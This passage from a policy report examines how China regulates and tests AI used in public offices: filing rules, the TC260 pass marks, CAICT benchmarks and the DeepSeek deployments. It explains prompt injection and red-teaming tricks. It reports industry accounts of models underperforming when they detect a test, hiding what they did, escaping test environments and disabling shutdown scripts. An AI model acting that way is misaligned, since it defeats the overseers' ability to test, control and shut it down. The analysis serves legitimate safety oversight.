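In its notice of 20 November 2026, CAC cited the Measures as the basis for filing, so they are still in force. Since 15 July 2026, separate measures have also applied to AI that interacts in a human-like way. Kiryanov (2026) reported in *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ*, for the Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, that large developers had begun switching off AI characters before that date. This suggests that binding rules with a start date can change products quickly.

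CAC also consulted until 2 August 2026 on a revised draft of the *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2026), the State Council regulation on internet information services. The draft would write the security assessment into this regulation, which outranks the Interim Measures. But the assessment would still be triggered by a service's capacity to influence public opinion or mobilise the public, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026). A tool that only officials see would probably still not need one.

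CAC enforces its rules on AI. In a 2026 campaign, cyberspace authorities removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors, but not wrong answers from public offices.

### Public service or office tool?

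Under Article 2, the Interim Measures apply only to services that generate content for the public in mainland China. The article exempts companies, research institutions, public cultural bodies, professional bodies, "etc." if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The list doesn't name government departments, but "etc." could cover them.

CAC narrowed the scope after consulting on a draft in April 2023. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, wrote in *平衡与发展* that the final text excludes research and internal use. They considered this a relief for companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own work.

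On that reading, the Measures cover a hotline assistant that talks to residents but not a tool that drafts memos for officials. It is less clear whether they cover a tool that reads a benefit application and advises an official to reject it. The applicant never uses the tool and may not know it exists, but can lose money because of it. The more natural reading is that the Measures do not apply, because the official uses the AI and the applicant receives an administrative decision. One could argue, however, that the office is indirectly providing an AI service to the public.

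A service covered by the rules does not always have to file. A hotline assistant must comply with the general duties, but it needs a security assessment only if it can influence public opinion or mobilise people. An assistant that serves a whole city might meet that condition, while one that only explains how to renew a driving licence seems less likely to.

The guidelines of October 2025 close part of this gap. CAC and the NDRC told departments that provide large-model services to comply with the Interim Measures and to complete filing and security assessment "in accordance with law", so existing law still determines who must file. But they also told departments to use only filed, market-tested models for general tasks such as document drafting. The underlying model in an internal drafting tool should therefore have been filed, even if the tool itself was not.

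### How many failures can a passing model have?

The tests used for filing come from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. In February 2024 it published the technical document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended national standard, so companies are generally not legally required to follow it, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing and registration.

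Both texts list 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or promoting violence, and nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, and seven violate other people's rights, including by harming their health or privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as those providing medical information.

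The provider builds banks of test questions, draws a random sample and counts the failures. The main numbers are the same in both versions.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% | 100 |
| Model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% | 15 |
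| Model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |
| Training data, checked by hand | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 96% | 160 |

People check the first sample by hand, and the provider then runs a similar check with software, such as keyword searches or a classification model. The pass mark for both checks is 90 per cent. For training data, the software check must cover at least a tenth of the total, and 98 per cent of the data checked must be clean.

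The thousand questions cover topics where trouble is likely, so a model that fails a hundred of them may fail far fewer ordinary questions, such as those about bus passes. Without the limit of 15 wrongful refusals, a provider could pass the first test with a model that refused anything sensitive. The questions that a model should answer cover China's political system, history and customs, as well as gender, age and health.

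Neither text sets a minimum score for each risk, and failures are counted together. This is a weakness for public services, because good results on political content can offset terrible results on accuracy. The question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, but only 20 for each of the others. Inaccuracy and unreliability, which are two of the others, could therefore account for only 40 of the 2,000 questions, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of them. A model could fail all 20 and still be allowed 80 more failures.

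Outside those questions, the State Administration for Market Regulation treats accuracy largely as a documentation requirement. Providers must take technical measures to reduce errors, and the assessor checks whether the model's technical plans include them. The standard sets no maximum error rate for facts, forms or advice.

The 2025 version mentions government work more directly, adding social governance and public security to the settings that need protection "appropriate to the level of risk and the scenario". Earlier examples included medical information and psychological counselling. The provider has to decide what protection is appropriate in a given setting, such as a police station, and the assessor again checks that the provider's plans include such measures.

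### Who marks the test

Under the 2024 document, a provider may assess itself or hire a third party. If it assesses itself, the organisation's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part must sign the report. The legal representative may also sign in one of the other two roles, so two people can be enough.

TC260 also allows for models that fail some provisions. In that case, the report's overall conclusion is that the model "partially" meets the requirements, and the provider explains what it has done and how it plans to meet the rest. The document does not tell the authorities to reject such a report, though they may still do so or run their own tests.

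Developers who assess their own models may also test them on questions used in training. The 2025 standard suggests that developers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test the model again. Its sections on training and question banks do not require developers to keep those questions out of the final test. A model can learn to handle familiar questions without becoming safer on new ones. The standard calls for monthly updates to the final test banks, which reduce this risk but do not remove it.

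TC260's 2024 text also has a line saying providers should watch for long-term dangers, such as AI that deceives humans or copies itself, but it sets no test for these dangers.

### Rules for government offices

The October 2025 guidelines are the closest thing China has to a general set of launch rules for AI in public offices. CAC and the NDRC describe them as a "work orientation and basic reference" for departments at all levels. They name 13 reference scenarios:

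| Area | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Government services | Answering questions, help with paperwork, matching people and firms with policies |
| Social governance | Inspection patrols, law enforcement support, market risk prediction |
| Office work | Drafting, information retrieval, assigning tasks |
| Decision support | Disaster warnings, emergency response, policy assessment, project review |

The agencies assign large models a "supportive" role. A model may pre-fill a form, suggest how to handle a case or warn of a flood, while staff remain responsible for the work. Tong'an district earlier requested AI that would itself approve night-time construction, which would now be hard to reconcile with the guidelines.

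For services to the public, departments must "strictly" enforce content review. They can choose methods such as manual review, automatic control of the output and checks by several models, depending on the setting and on technical capability. The guidelines don't require a person to read every answer. Such a requirement would defeat the purpose of an overnight chatbot but would make sense for a letter rejecting a benefit claim, and the guidelines don't distinguish between the two.

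For general uses, such as answering questions and drafting, departments should use only models that are on file. For specialised uses, including law enforcement support, they may train their own models with expert knowledge and specialised data, and CAC and the NDRC do not repeat the filing condition for these models. A police department's internal model may therefore fall outside both the Interim Measures and the filed-models rule, although its mistakes could do much more harm than errors in routine drafting. The guidelines' own testing provision still applies.

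### Shared models for counties

CAC and the NDRC also want to limit the number of models. Provinces may run models centrally and offer them to lower levels of government, and cities must follow their province's unified requirements. Counties and the levels below them should use the models and computing resources of the government above them instead of building their own, but only "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions.

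Sharing a model across a province is partly about money, since the agencies warn against duplicate construction and "model silos". It also makes sense for safety, because a county office is unlikely to employ people who can test a large model, while a province can hire them once for all its counties. However, a fault in a shared model can reach every county at the same time, and the province's test cannot cover the documents and procedures that each county connects to the model.

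### An undefined test before launch

Unlike most of the scenario lists, the guidelines call for testing before launch. Departments should conduct "thorough" testing of the model's algorithms and output, the application's functions, and the system's configuration, connected data and security weaknesses. They should fix any problems they find. After launch, they should monitor accuracy, response times and risks, audit the logs and keep an emergency plan.

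Those are sensible things to test. Testing the connected data is particularly important because a sound, filed model can still return last year's subsidy rules if someone connects it to the wrong folder.

But a department could follow the guidelines and still test very little. They set no accuracy threshold for any of the 13 scenarios, so Tong'an's service centre could keep its 80 per cent goal for an approval checker. They also instruct departments to fix problems without specifying which ones must delay the launch.

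CAC and the NDRC also do not require an independent tester, so the supplier or the office that proposed the project could run the tests. Outside testing is available, according to the firms that sell it. In a promotional account published by Huanqiu, the security company Yongxin Zhicheng says it checked a provincial government assistant before its launch in 2025. Its service covers factual accuracy and resistance to attacks, and can compare candidate models. The account is evidence that a department can buy such a test, but it does not show that the test was good or that other departments bought one.

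Departments don't have to publish their results either. They must display a warning about the model's limitations and label its output, but without a published error rate, residents can't tell how often the system is wrong.

The guidelines set no penalty for skipping the test. Officials may still comply because two powerful central agencies have told them to, and because a public failure could damage their careers. This pressure can work in China, but only if superiors notice a problem.

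One of the guidelines' funding suggestions works against the safety requirements. CAC and the NDRC encourage arrangements in which companies build and run the systems and governments pay for the service according to use. A supplier then earns more when the office sends it more cases, including cases that the system handles badly. The agencies warn departments against "forced or ineffective usage", but leave it to departments to write safeguards against it into their contracts.

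### Secrets and the Cybersecurity Law

The guidelines are much stricter about secrets. Departments must keep classified information off the internet, install safeguards that stop staff from entering secrets into unclassified models, and manage secrecy from when they choose a model until they retire it. They must also watch for harmless-looking data that reveals something sensitive when a model combines it. The Law on Guarding State Secrets backs these instructions, and officials who leak secrets can face discipline or prosecution. Officials therefore have a clearer personal reason to prevent leaks than to measure how often the system misjudges applications.

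The national legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, adding its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. It does not require a permit office or its supplier to run a particular test.

The amendment also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan, which applies to especially serious consequences such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure. This gives operators a strong reason to guard against hackers, but it is unlikely to help someone who loses a benefit because a secure system gave bad advice.

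### Standards still to come

In the October guidelines, CAC and the NDRC called for faster work on national standards for government models, including standards for evaluating how well applications work. These standards could supply the missing thresholds. Zheng, Zhang and Zhang (2025) wrote in *Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures* that standards for generative AI were still at an early stage and clearly too few.

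Some general standards already exist. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025) sets out measures and methods for evaluating how large models understand and generate content. In December 2025, the Internet Society of China, an industry association, issued *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求*, which covers the capabilities agents need in different scenarios. A city could write either standard into a contract, but because both are general, it would still have to decide how many wrong answers about housing benefit it could accept.

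### Medical devices as a stricter model

Medical devices face stricter requirements before launch. Under State Council regulations, a manufacturer must register a medium- or high-risk device before selling it and submit evidence that it is safe and effective, which can include clinical trials. Provincial regulators register medium-risk devices, and the National Medical Products Administration registers high-risk ones. Selling an unregistered device can bring a fine of up to 30 times the value of the goods.

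Under 2021 guidance from the National Medical Products Administration, software counts as a medical device if its core function is to analyse scans or other data from medical devices for a medical purpose. If the algorithm is relatively new to medicine and helps doctors make decisions, the software belongs in the highest risk class.

The model that Peking University Shenzhen Hospital wanted for intensive care might well qualify as a medical device, because it would interpret patients' readings and suggest treatment. Its supplier would then have to satisfy a regulator, regardless of what the hospital's scenario entry left out. But a triage chatbot like the one Xiamen requested would fall outside device law under the 2021 guidance if it works only from patients' descriptions of their symptoms, even though its mistakes could be fatal.

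Sector law therefore protects patients better than people who deal with most other government offices. Tools that screen benefit claims or rank police warnings have no equivalent product regulator. But the protection for patients depends on the kind of data a product analyses as well as the harm it could do.

### Do agents need filing and testing?

The CAC and NDRC guidelines gave large models a supportive role but also encouraged departments to explore AI agents. That role is in tension with the use of agents, because CAICT and Peking University's December 2025 report on government agents includes independent decision-making in its definition of them.

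On 8 May 2026, CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued implementation opinions on AI agents. In CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an agency official named the main risks as privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control over an agent's behaviour.

Accounts of the document differ in how strict they make it sound. In its commentary, Geopolitechs expects agents in sensitive sectors to face filing, testing and recalls, and expects stricter rules for those used in government approvals, courts and policing. The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), mentions standards and a general call for safety and security, but not filing or testing.

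The opinions go beyond a call for standards, but their instructions are addressed to regulators. Under point 11, cyberspace authorities and other regulators are to decide where agents may operate in "sensitive sectors and key industries", then apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls in accordance with existing laws, regulations and standards. The opinions themselves place no specific filing or testing requirement on companies, and they contain no deadline, test method or penalty.

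In a separate point, the three agencies support mandatory standards for agents in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. Sinocism, a newsletter on China, translates the passage the same way. Mandatory standards would have much more force than GB/T 45654-2025. The examples don't include government services or courts, although later points encourage agents that assist with administrative approvals, review evidence and draft legal documents.

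The opinions do not list the sensitive sectors. For lower-risk uses, such as entertainment and office work, the agencies prefer self-assessment, reporting and industry self-regulation. An agent that sorts applications in a permit office could be classified as either sensitive or office work, and a department that wants to launch quickly has a reason to choose office work.

Another provision distinguishes decisions that only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those that an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know what an agent does and the final say over its actions. In a shopping app, the user is also the person who bears the loss from a mistake, but in a permit office the user may be the official, and the opinions do not give the applicant the same rights.

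Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reports that MIIT issued a concrete rule on 6 November 2026 for phones, tablets, wearables and other telecoms devices with preinstalled agents. The ministry calls for risk assessment and better testing before these devices may connect to the network. Before offering users an upgrade for devices already in use, a company must prepare a plan and submit it to experts. The rule does not cover agents that run on a government office's own servers.

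## What do Chinese AI safety tests measure?

Suppose a disabled resident asks her city's AI benefits assistant whether she can claim a care allowance. The city raised the income limit in January, but the assistant uses last year's figure and tells her that she earns too much. Its answer contains nothing political or insulting and reveals no private data, so testers looking for forbidden content or security holes would pass it. They would have to compare the answer with the current rules to find the mistake.

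Chinese companies, institutes and public bodies run four main kinds of AI test. Content security tests check for illegal or forbidden output. Cybersecurity tests check for ways to break into a system, trick it or extract private data. Reliability tests measure how often a system is right on a particular task, and would catch the wrong answer about the allowance. Frontier-risk tests check for the most severe dangers, such as loss of human control.

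| Kind of test | Compulsory? | Who runs it | Public results | What testers examine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content security | Yes, for services that must file | The provider or an outside tester | A list of filed services, without scores | Mostly a model's answers to set questions |
| Cybersecurity and data leakage | Security duties are binding, but the Cybersecurity Law sets no specific AI test | Operators, security firms, CAICT, state cybersecurity bodies | Official warnings and some anonymised results | Bare models and working systems |
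| Reliability in a task | Rarely, outside medical devices | The department, its supplier or a tester they hire | Few | Ideally the working system |
| Frontier risks | No | CAICT, research laboratories and independent groups | Some, often anonymised | Mostly bare models |

A bare model receives text and returns text. The benefits assistant also includes the city's instructions to the model, a folder of local rules, perhaps a database of claimants, and the staff who read its output. Each part can fail separately. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the standards committee TC260, warns that attackers can tamper with a system's documents, web sources or stored memory after the model is in use. Testing the bare model could not reveal such tampering.

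### Forbidden content

Content tests have the strongest legal basis, because providers of some public services use them in their regulatory filings. A November 2025 CAICT report on AI safety found that foreign evaluations tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

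Even for forbidden content, a clean set of answers can be misleading. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and when CAICT and the technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, they found sensitive material in 6 per cent of these steps. CAICT called this a new type of content risk. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, reports in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at three times its usual rate when testers tried to lure it into doing so. It is hard to judge how bad that is without the usual rate, which could have been 1 per cent or 20. But a model that behaves well on plain questions may do much worse when someone tries to trick it.

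The wrong answer about the care allowance could count as a failure, because inaccurate content is on the official list of risks for services with higher safety requirements. But to catch it, the tester would have to ask about that city's allowance and know the new income limit. The company that files the underlying model sells it nationwide, so it has little reason to write such a question.

Content tests are even less suited to policing systems. The software that Huli district wanted for watching "persons of concern" might produce only a name and a risk score. A tester could look for discriminatory language and find none, even if the system wrongly flagged migrant workers twice as often as other residents. The police could discover this disparity only by comparing the system's warnings with what people in each group actually did.

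### Break-ins and leaks

In early 2026, many people in China installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. By mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, was warning of malicious plug-ins, known software flaws and misread instructions. It also warned of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them, for example by leaking data.

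A city could turn that last warning into a test. Testers would hide an instruction in a mock permit application asking the agent to attach the previous applicant's file, then check whether the agent followed it. They would need to test the working system, because the model alone has no access to the office's files. The model can still leak personal data from its training data, so testers have to check for that separately.

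After CNCERT's warnings, TC260 drafted a practice guide for installing, using and removing OpenClaw. The AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, ran security tests on cloud companies that host the agent, according to AI Safety in China. Testing hosts is efficient because a fix by one cloud company can protect thousands of users, but it would not reveal whether a particular permit office had given its agent access to too many records.

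Some security weaknesses let an attacker waste a model's computing power without stealing any data. Researchers at Peking University found that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly, as could random garbled characters. Later versions may not have this flaw, but a similar one in a model that a whole province shares would let a prankster use up computing power that many county offices need.

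CAICT has also tested whether models would help someone carry out cyberattacks. In 2025 it examined 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. When testers used advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time. They resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

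These figures are worrying, but they describe the models on their own. An office can reduce the danger by restricting what its chatbot will discuss, or increase it by letting an agent run code. ChinAI points out that CAICT also anonymises most of its results. A city that builds its hotline on one of the 15 models may therefore be unable to find out whether its model is one of the two high-risk ones.

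### Getting the answer right

A reliability test for the benefits assistant would be simple to design but take a lot of work to run. The city could collect several hundred past claims, ask experienced staff to confirm the right decision under the current rules, and run the claims through the complete system. It would have to count wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately. The city could then plant errors in some of the recommendations and see how many its staff caught.

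Outside medical devices, China has no general pass mark for this kind of test, and the October 2025 guidelines leave the standard to each department.

Most of the results that CAICT published in 2025 concerned hallucinations and the security of coding models. Hallucination tests help a city choose between models, because one that often invents facts is a poor basis for any public service. But the assistant in the example accurately repeated an outdated rule from the city's folder, so a model with a perfect hallucination score would have made the same mistake.

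Some Chinese experts want more testing of systems in their actual settings. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told the state broadcaster that tests should change with the technology and the scenario, and that regulators should combine companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks (央广网, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). A spot check using real claims would probably have exposed the old income limit quickly.

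### CAICT's new benchmark and its 2026 tests

CAICT runs the best-known series of AI safety tests in China. Its AI Safety Benchmark dates from April 2024 and originally covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. In 2025, Ding compared three Chinese safety evaluations and thought this one clearly stood out for its regular updates.

On 10 February 2026, CAICT released version 2.0, which adds three parts. One covers frontier risks, including deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields and what CAICT calls model self-awareness. Another covers safety in particular scenarios, such as energy, finance and transport, and the third covers agents and the platforms they run on. The scenario part could later include benefits offices or police stations, though the examples so far are industries.

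The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on users' own devices. CAICT found that the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is probably its most important finding for public offices, because an agent might decline to write an insulting letter to an applicant but still delete the applicant's file if someone tells it to. As departments move from chatbots to agents, good content scores will become a weaker guide to the harm a system can do.

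CAICT then invited companies to register for a larger round of tests in June and July 2026, with certificates and published results to follow. The round has five categories: the safety of AI itself, development platforms, applications, security tools that use AI, and infrastructure. Individual tests assess, for example, the safety of coding models, the trustworthiness of development platforms, the safety of AI smartphones, and the performance of agents that automate security work. Another test measures how much of a coding job AI does by itself, which is closer to capability than to safety.

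None of these tests requires a supplier to show that its system gives correct advice at a government counter. The tests announced for the first half of the year cover only part of the new benchmark, and according to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier and scenario risks.

Companies choose whether to register, so one that expects a bad result can stay away, and the published scores may make the industry look safer than it is. Anonymity makes it easier to attract participants, since a company can learn about its weaknesses without public embarrassment, but it also makes the results much less useful to buyers. A certificate helps buyers a little, but one for a phone or a coding model is no evidence that a benefits assistant is safe.

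### Testing for severe dangers

Researchers who test for frontier risks usually give a model a dangerous task in a closed environment and watch how far it gets. Shanghai AI Lab and two partner institutions did this for hacking skills with PACEbench. Models in earlier tests often had to exploit only one isolated flaw, but the PACEbench team built networks of several machines, did not tell the model which ones were vulnerable, and added working defences. Some of the seven leading models tested managed simple tasks with a single flaw, but all did much worse on the complex networks and none got past the defences. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks.

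TC260 gave a less reassuring account in September 2026, writing that advanced models had repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks. This account is not based on a rerun of PACEbench, so comparing the two cannot show exactly how much models improved. The comparison does suggest that a city should not rely on a year-old finding that a model is harmless.

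Concordia AI addresses this problem by repeating the measurements on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduced the first version, which tracked cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By the first quarter of 2026, Concordia was reporting that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

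Version 2.0 followed on 19 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The August update had the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. The headline does not identify the threshold or the models, so a department cannot use it alone to judge whether the model behind its hotline is a concern. Part of the rise may reflect changes to the platform, since a new version can include harder or different tests. Even so, the increase is large enough that a city using a highly capable model should find out how that model scored.

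The damage a deceptive model could do in a public office depends on what it can access. It would have little opportunity to do harm as a chatbot that only explains parking permits, but far more as an agent with passwords to a city's databases. Testers who examined only the model, without those passwords, would not have seen how it uses them.

Frontier tests also have a weakness that better question banks will not fix. TC260 cites industry reports that some models deliberately perform worse or hide what they have done once they recognise a test, and that others have disabled the scripts meant to shut them down. The committee treats this as a challenge to the validity of safety evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a good score may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

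### The safety framework and the bodies behind it

TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 2.0, from 2025, pairs risks with technical measures against them. It is not binding, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, but CAC guided the work, and the framework may preview future standards and regulations.

In version 2.0, TC260 also called for an AI safety assessment system. Building one is difficult because the science of measuring AI safety is still immature, in China and elsewhere, as the Carnegie Endowment notes. For example, researchers do not yet agree on what makes a good test of deception.

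The most useful part of version 2.0 for government offices may be its risk grading. TC260 set out five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The level depends on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates, so an intensive-care model ought to rank well above a chatbot that recommends parks. The grading would improve safety only if each level came with a required test.

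Version 3.0 replaced it on 14 September 2026 and focuses more on agents and robots. TC260 now lists risks such as stolen credentials, excessive permissions, hijacked goals and corrupted memory. Testers can study most of these properly only in a working system. TC260 also warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards in open-source models, and that developers cannot send a fix to every copy. A department that downloads and retrains such a model should therefore test its own copy again.

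The new framework is not mandatory either. But the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A supplier that ignores it takes some risk, even without a specific penalty.

On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up WG9, a working group on AI safety. Most of this work had previously been done by a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, chairs WG9. Its vice-chairs come from CNCERT and CAICT, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security-testing centre. At its first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising each other's test results.

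TC260's priorities for 2026 are more practical. They include grading the risks of AI applications, assessing how mature a company's security is, and writing standards for agents, guardrails, human-like chatbots and data protection. Of these, risk grading could matter most to public offices. If it leads to a standard that classes a benefits system as high risk, a city would find it harder to accept the supplier's word that the system works.

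The China AI Safety and Development Association can use public events to bring dangers to the attention of officials and companies. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that in 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But other bodies handle filing, standards and the main tests, so the association has no obvious way to stop a city from launching an unsafe system.

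### Should China make red-teaming compulsory?

In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this lets testers adapt to the model's answers. If a model refuses to write a virus, they might pose as a security teacher, split the job into harmless-looking steps or hide the request in a document.

Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require this regularly, according to Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute of AI governance at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zhang told the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, in an interview that ChinAI quotes, that the system depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

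This approach has some merit. A developer's own researchers usually see a new danger first, and they can investigate it before a regulator has designed a test. A compulsory exercise could also become a formality, with companies repeating last year's attacks to get a certificate. But researchers can report only what they look for. A company that never tries to make its model deceive anyone may have nothing to report, and it will look as safe as a company that tried hard and failed. Companies also have a commercial reason to delay a report that could hold up their next release.

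At least one official sees a gap in testing. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China urgently needed regular professional tests to check for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. According to 央广网's report, Wang did not call for a legal duty to red-team, but testing guardrails properly would involve much the same work.

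Official interest in severe risks has grown. In November 2025, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it judged the harm very serious but unlikely in the near term. Less than three months later, it added loss of control to its benchmark. By September 2026, TC260 was calling for work on shared principles for catastrophic risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times, and CAC had drawn attention to loss of control and to biological dangers involving AI.

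This is consistent with Zhang's account, since officials can take a danger seriously, put it in a framework and fund research on it without obliging any company to test for it. In the same framework, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority", which helps explain why it prefers guidance. In 2025, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* described this as CAC's general approach, in which TC260's yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence while holding back from new binding rules.

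In February 2026, 13 Chinese firms signed voluntary commitments on agent safety that the AI Industry Alliance had organised. These commitments can spread good habits, particularly if customers ask about them, but they do not bind firms that decline to sign.

Several legal scholars want stricter requirements. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed amending its model AI law, an unofficial draft, to require developers of foundation models and agents to monitor and assess extreme risks. Zhou Hui, who leads the group's work, also wants the State Council to be able to suspend dangerous AI development or deployment, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University have called for a permanent centre to assess open-source models. They think these models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capabilities could quickly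 change that.

A duty to assess extreme risks would fall mainly on developers. Their red teams might discover that a model lies to its operators or helps with cyberattacks, which a city would want to know before giving the model access to its databases. But the red teams would have no reason to check whether the model gets one city's income limit for a care allowance right. The city or its supplier would have to check that, and do so again each time the rules change.

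## What was tested when governments adopted DeepSeek and AI agents?

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Within about three weeks, Longgang district in Shenzhen had installed it for more than 20,000 civil servants. By early March, 72 provincial and city governments had adopted DeepSeek. In October, the central government published its guidelines for large models in public offices.

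OpenClaw, an agent that can operate a computer by itself, spread just as quickly in early 2026. Shenzhen's Futian district launched a version for government work on the weekend of 7–8 March. Three days later, the central government warned public agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

### Installing a model and relying on it

The count of 72 comes from Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) reports that these governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek but does not define the term.

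A government can install a model without depending on it. Because DeepSeek's R1 is open source, a city can run it on its own servers and decide later how to use it. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, had put R1 on its government network by 17 February 2025. *Govt bodies seek deep integration with AI tech* (Jiang, Li and Yuan, 2025) reports that Li Haigang, a city data official, was still describing plans to start with the complaint hotline and gradually bring in other departments. At least eight cities had announced DeepSeek projects by that day.

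Futian moved faster, introducing 70 "AI employees" for 240 administrative tasks on 18 February. These assistants combine DeepSeek with local information. Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China’s Cities Roll Out ‘AI Public Servants’* describes one use, in which an official uploads the record of a case discussion and the system drafts an administrative penalty within seconds. A mistake in the draft can lead to a wrongful fine if the official signs it after a quick look instead of checking it against the case file.

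Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, connected DeepSeek to a chatbot, its 12345 hotline and its emergency dispatch system. Liu Ning, a senior city official, said in March 2025 that the dispatch system could help save lives because it recommends first aid. It may, but bad first-aid advice can also kill, and Thome reports the claim without any medical test results.

Other officials wanted help with policy. An Wei, the Communist Party secretary of Zhengzhou, urged senior staff to use models such as DeepSeek for analysis and decisions, and officials in the Guangxi city of Laibin received similar instructions. According to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI*, this was the first time officials had been urged to use a specific model when making decisions.

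These uses need different tests. A tester can check a document's margins against a template and a penalty against the law. Policy advice often has no single right answer, so experts would have to judge it, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Such advice was probably still a small part of government AI use in early 2025, since Thome found that governments were mostly using AI to serve residents and businesses.

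### Shenzhen's "rigorous testing"

Shenzhen's government told residents that it had tested DeepSeek rigorously before deploying it and that human staff would remain available around the clock. Thome reports this statement but gives no test questions, pass mark or failure rate.

The city extended DeepSeek services to all its districts and departments on 16 February, less than four weeks after R1 came out. The Spring Festival holiday took up one of those weeks. Engineers still had enough time to check that the servers could handle heavy use and that the model refused forbidden requests.

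They could also have checked its work, though this would have been a big job. Running 100 past cases for each of Futian's 240 tasks would produce 24,000 results, which 20 people could check in 12 working days if each checked 100 a day. A test on that scale would have been worth publishing, but it would still have missed most errors that occur once in a thousand cases.

"Rigorous testing" could therefore mean anything from a security scan to a thorough trial on real cases. Residents can more easily check the promise of human staff by asking for a person and seeing whether one answers.

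### What do the cities' figures measure?

Several cities published impressive results within weeks of adopting DeepSeek. Futian's best-known figures appear in Sixth Tone, which attributes them to district reports, and in Xinhua's *Chinese cities embrace DeepSeek-powered services to accelerate smart governance* (2025). The table shows how much detail these and other press accounts give about how the results were measured.

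| Published result | Who reported it | Sample | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futian, 2025: format corrections over 95% accurate | District government | Not given | Not given |
| Futian, 2025: document review time down 90% | District government | Not given | Earlier time not given |
| Futian, 2025: requests sorted correctly 95% of the time | District government | Not given | 70%, method not given |
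| Guangzhou, 2025: hotline wait down 43% | City government | Not given | Earlier wait not given |
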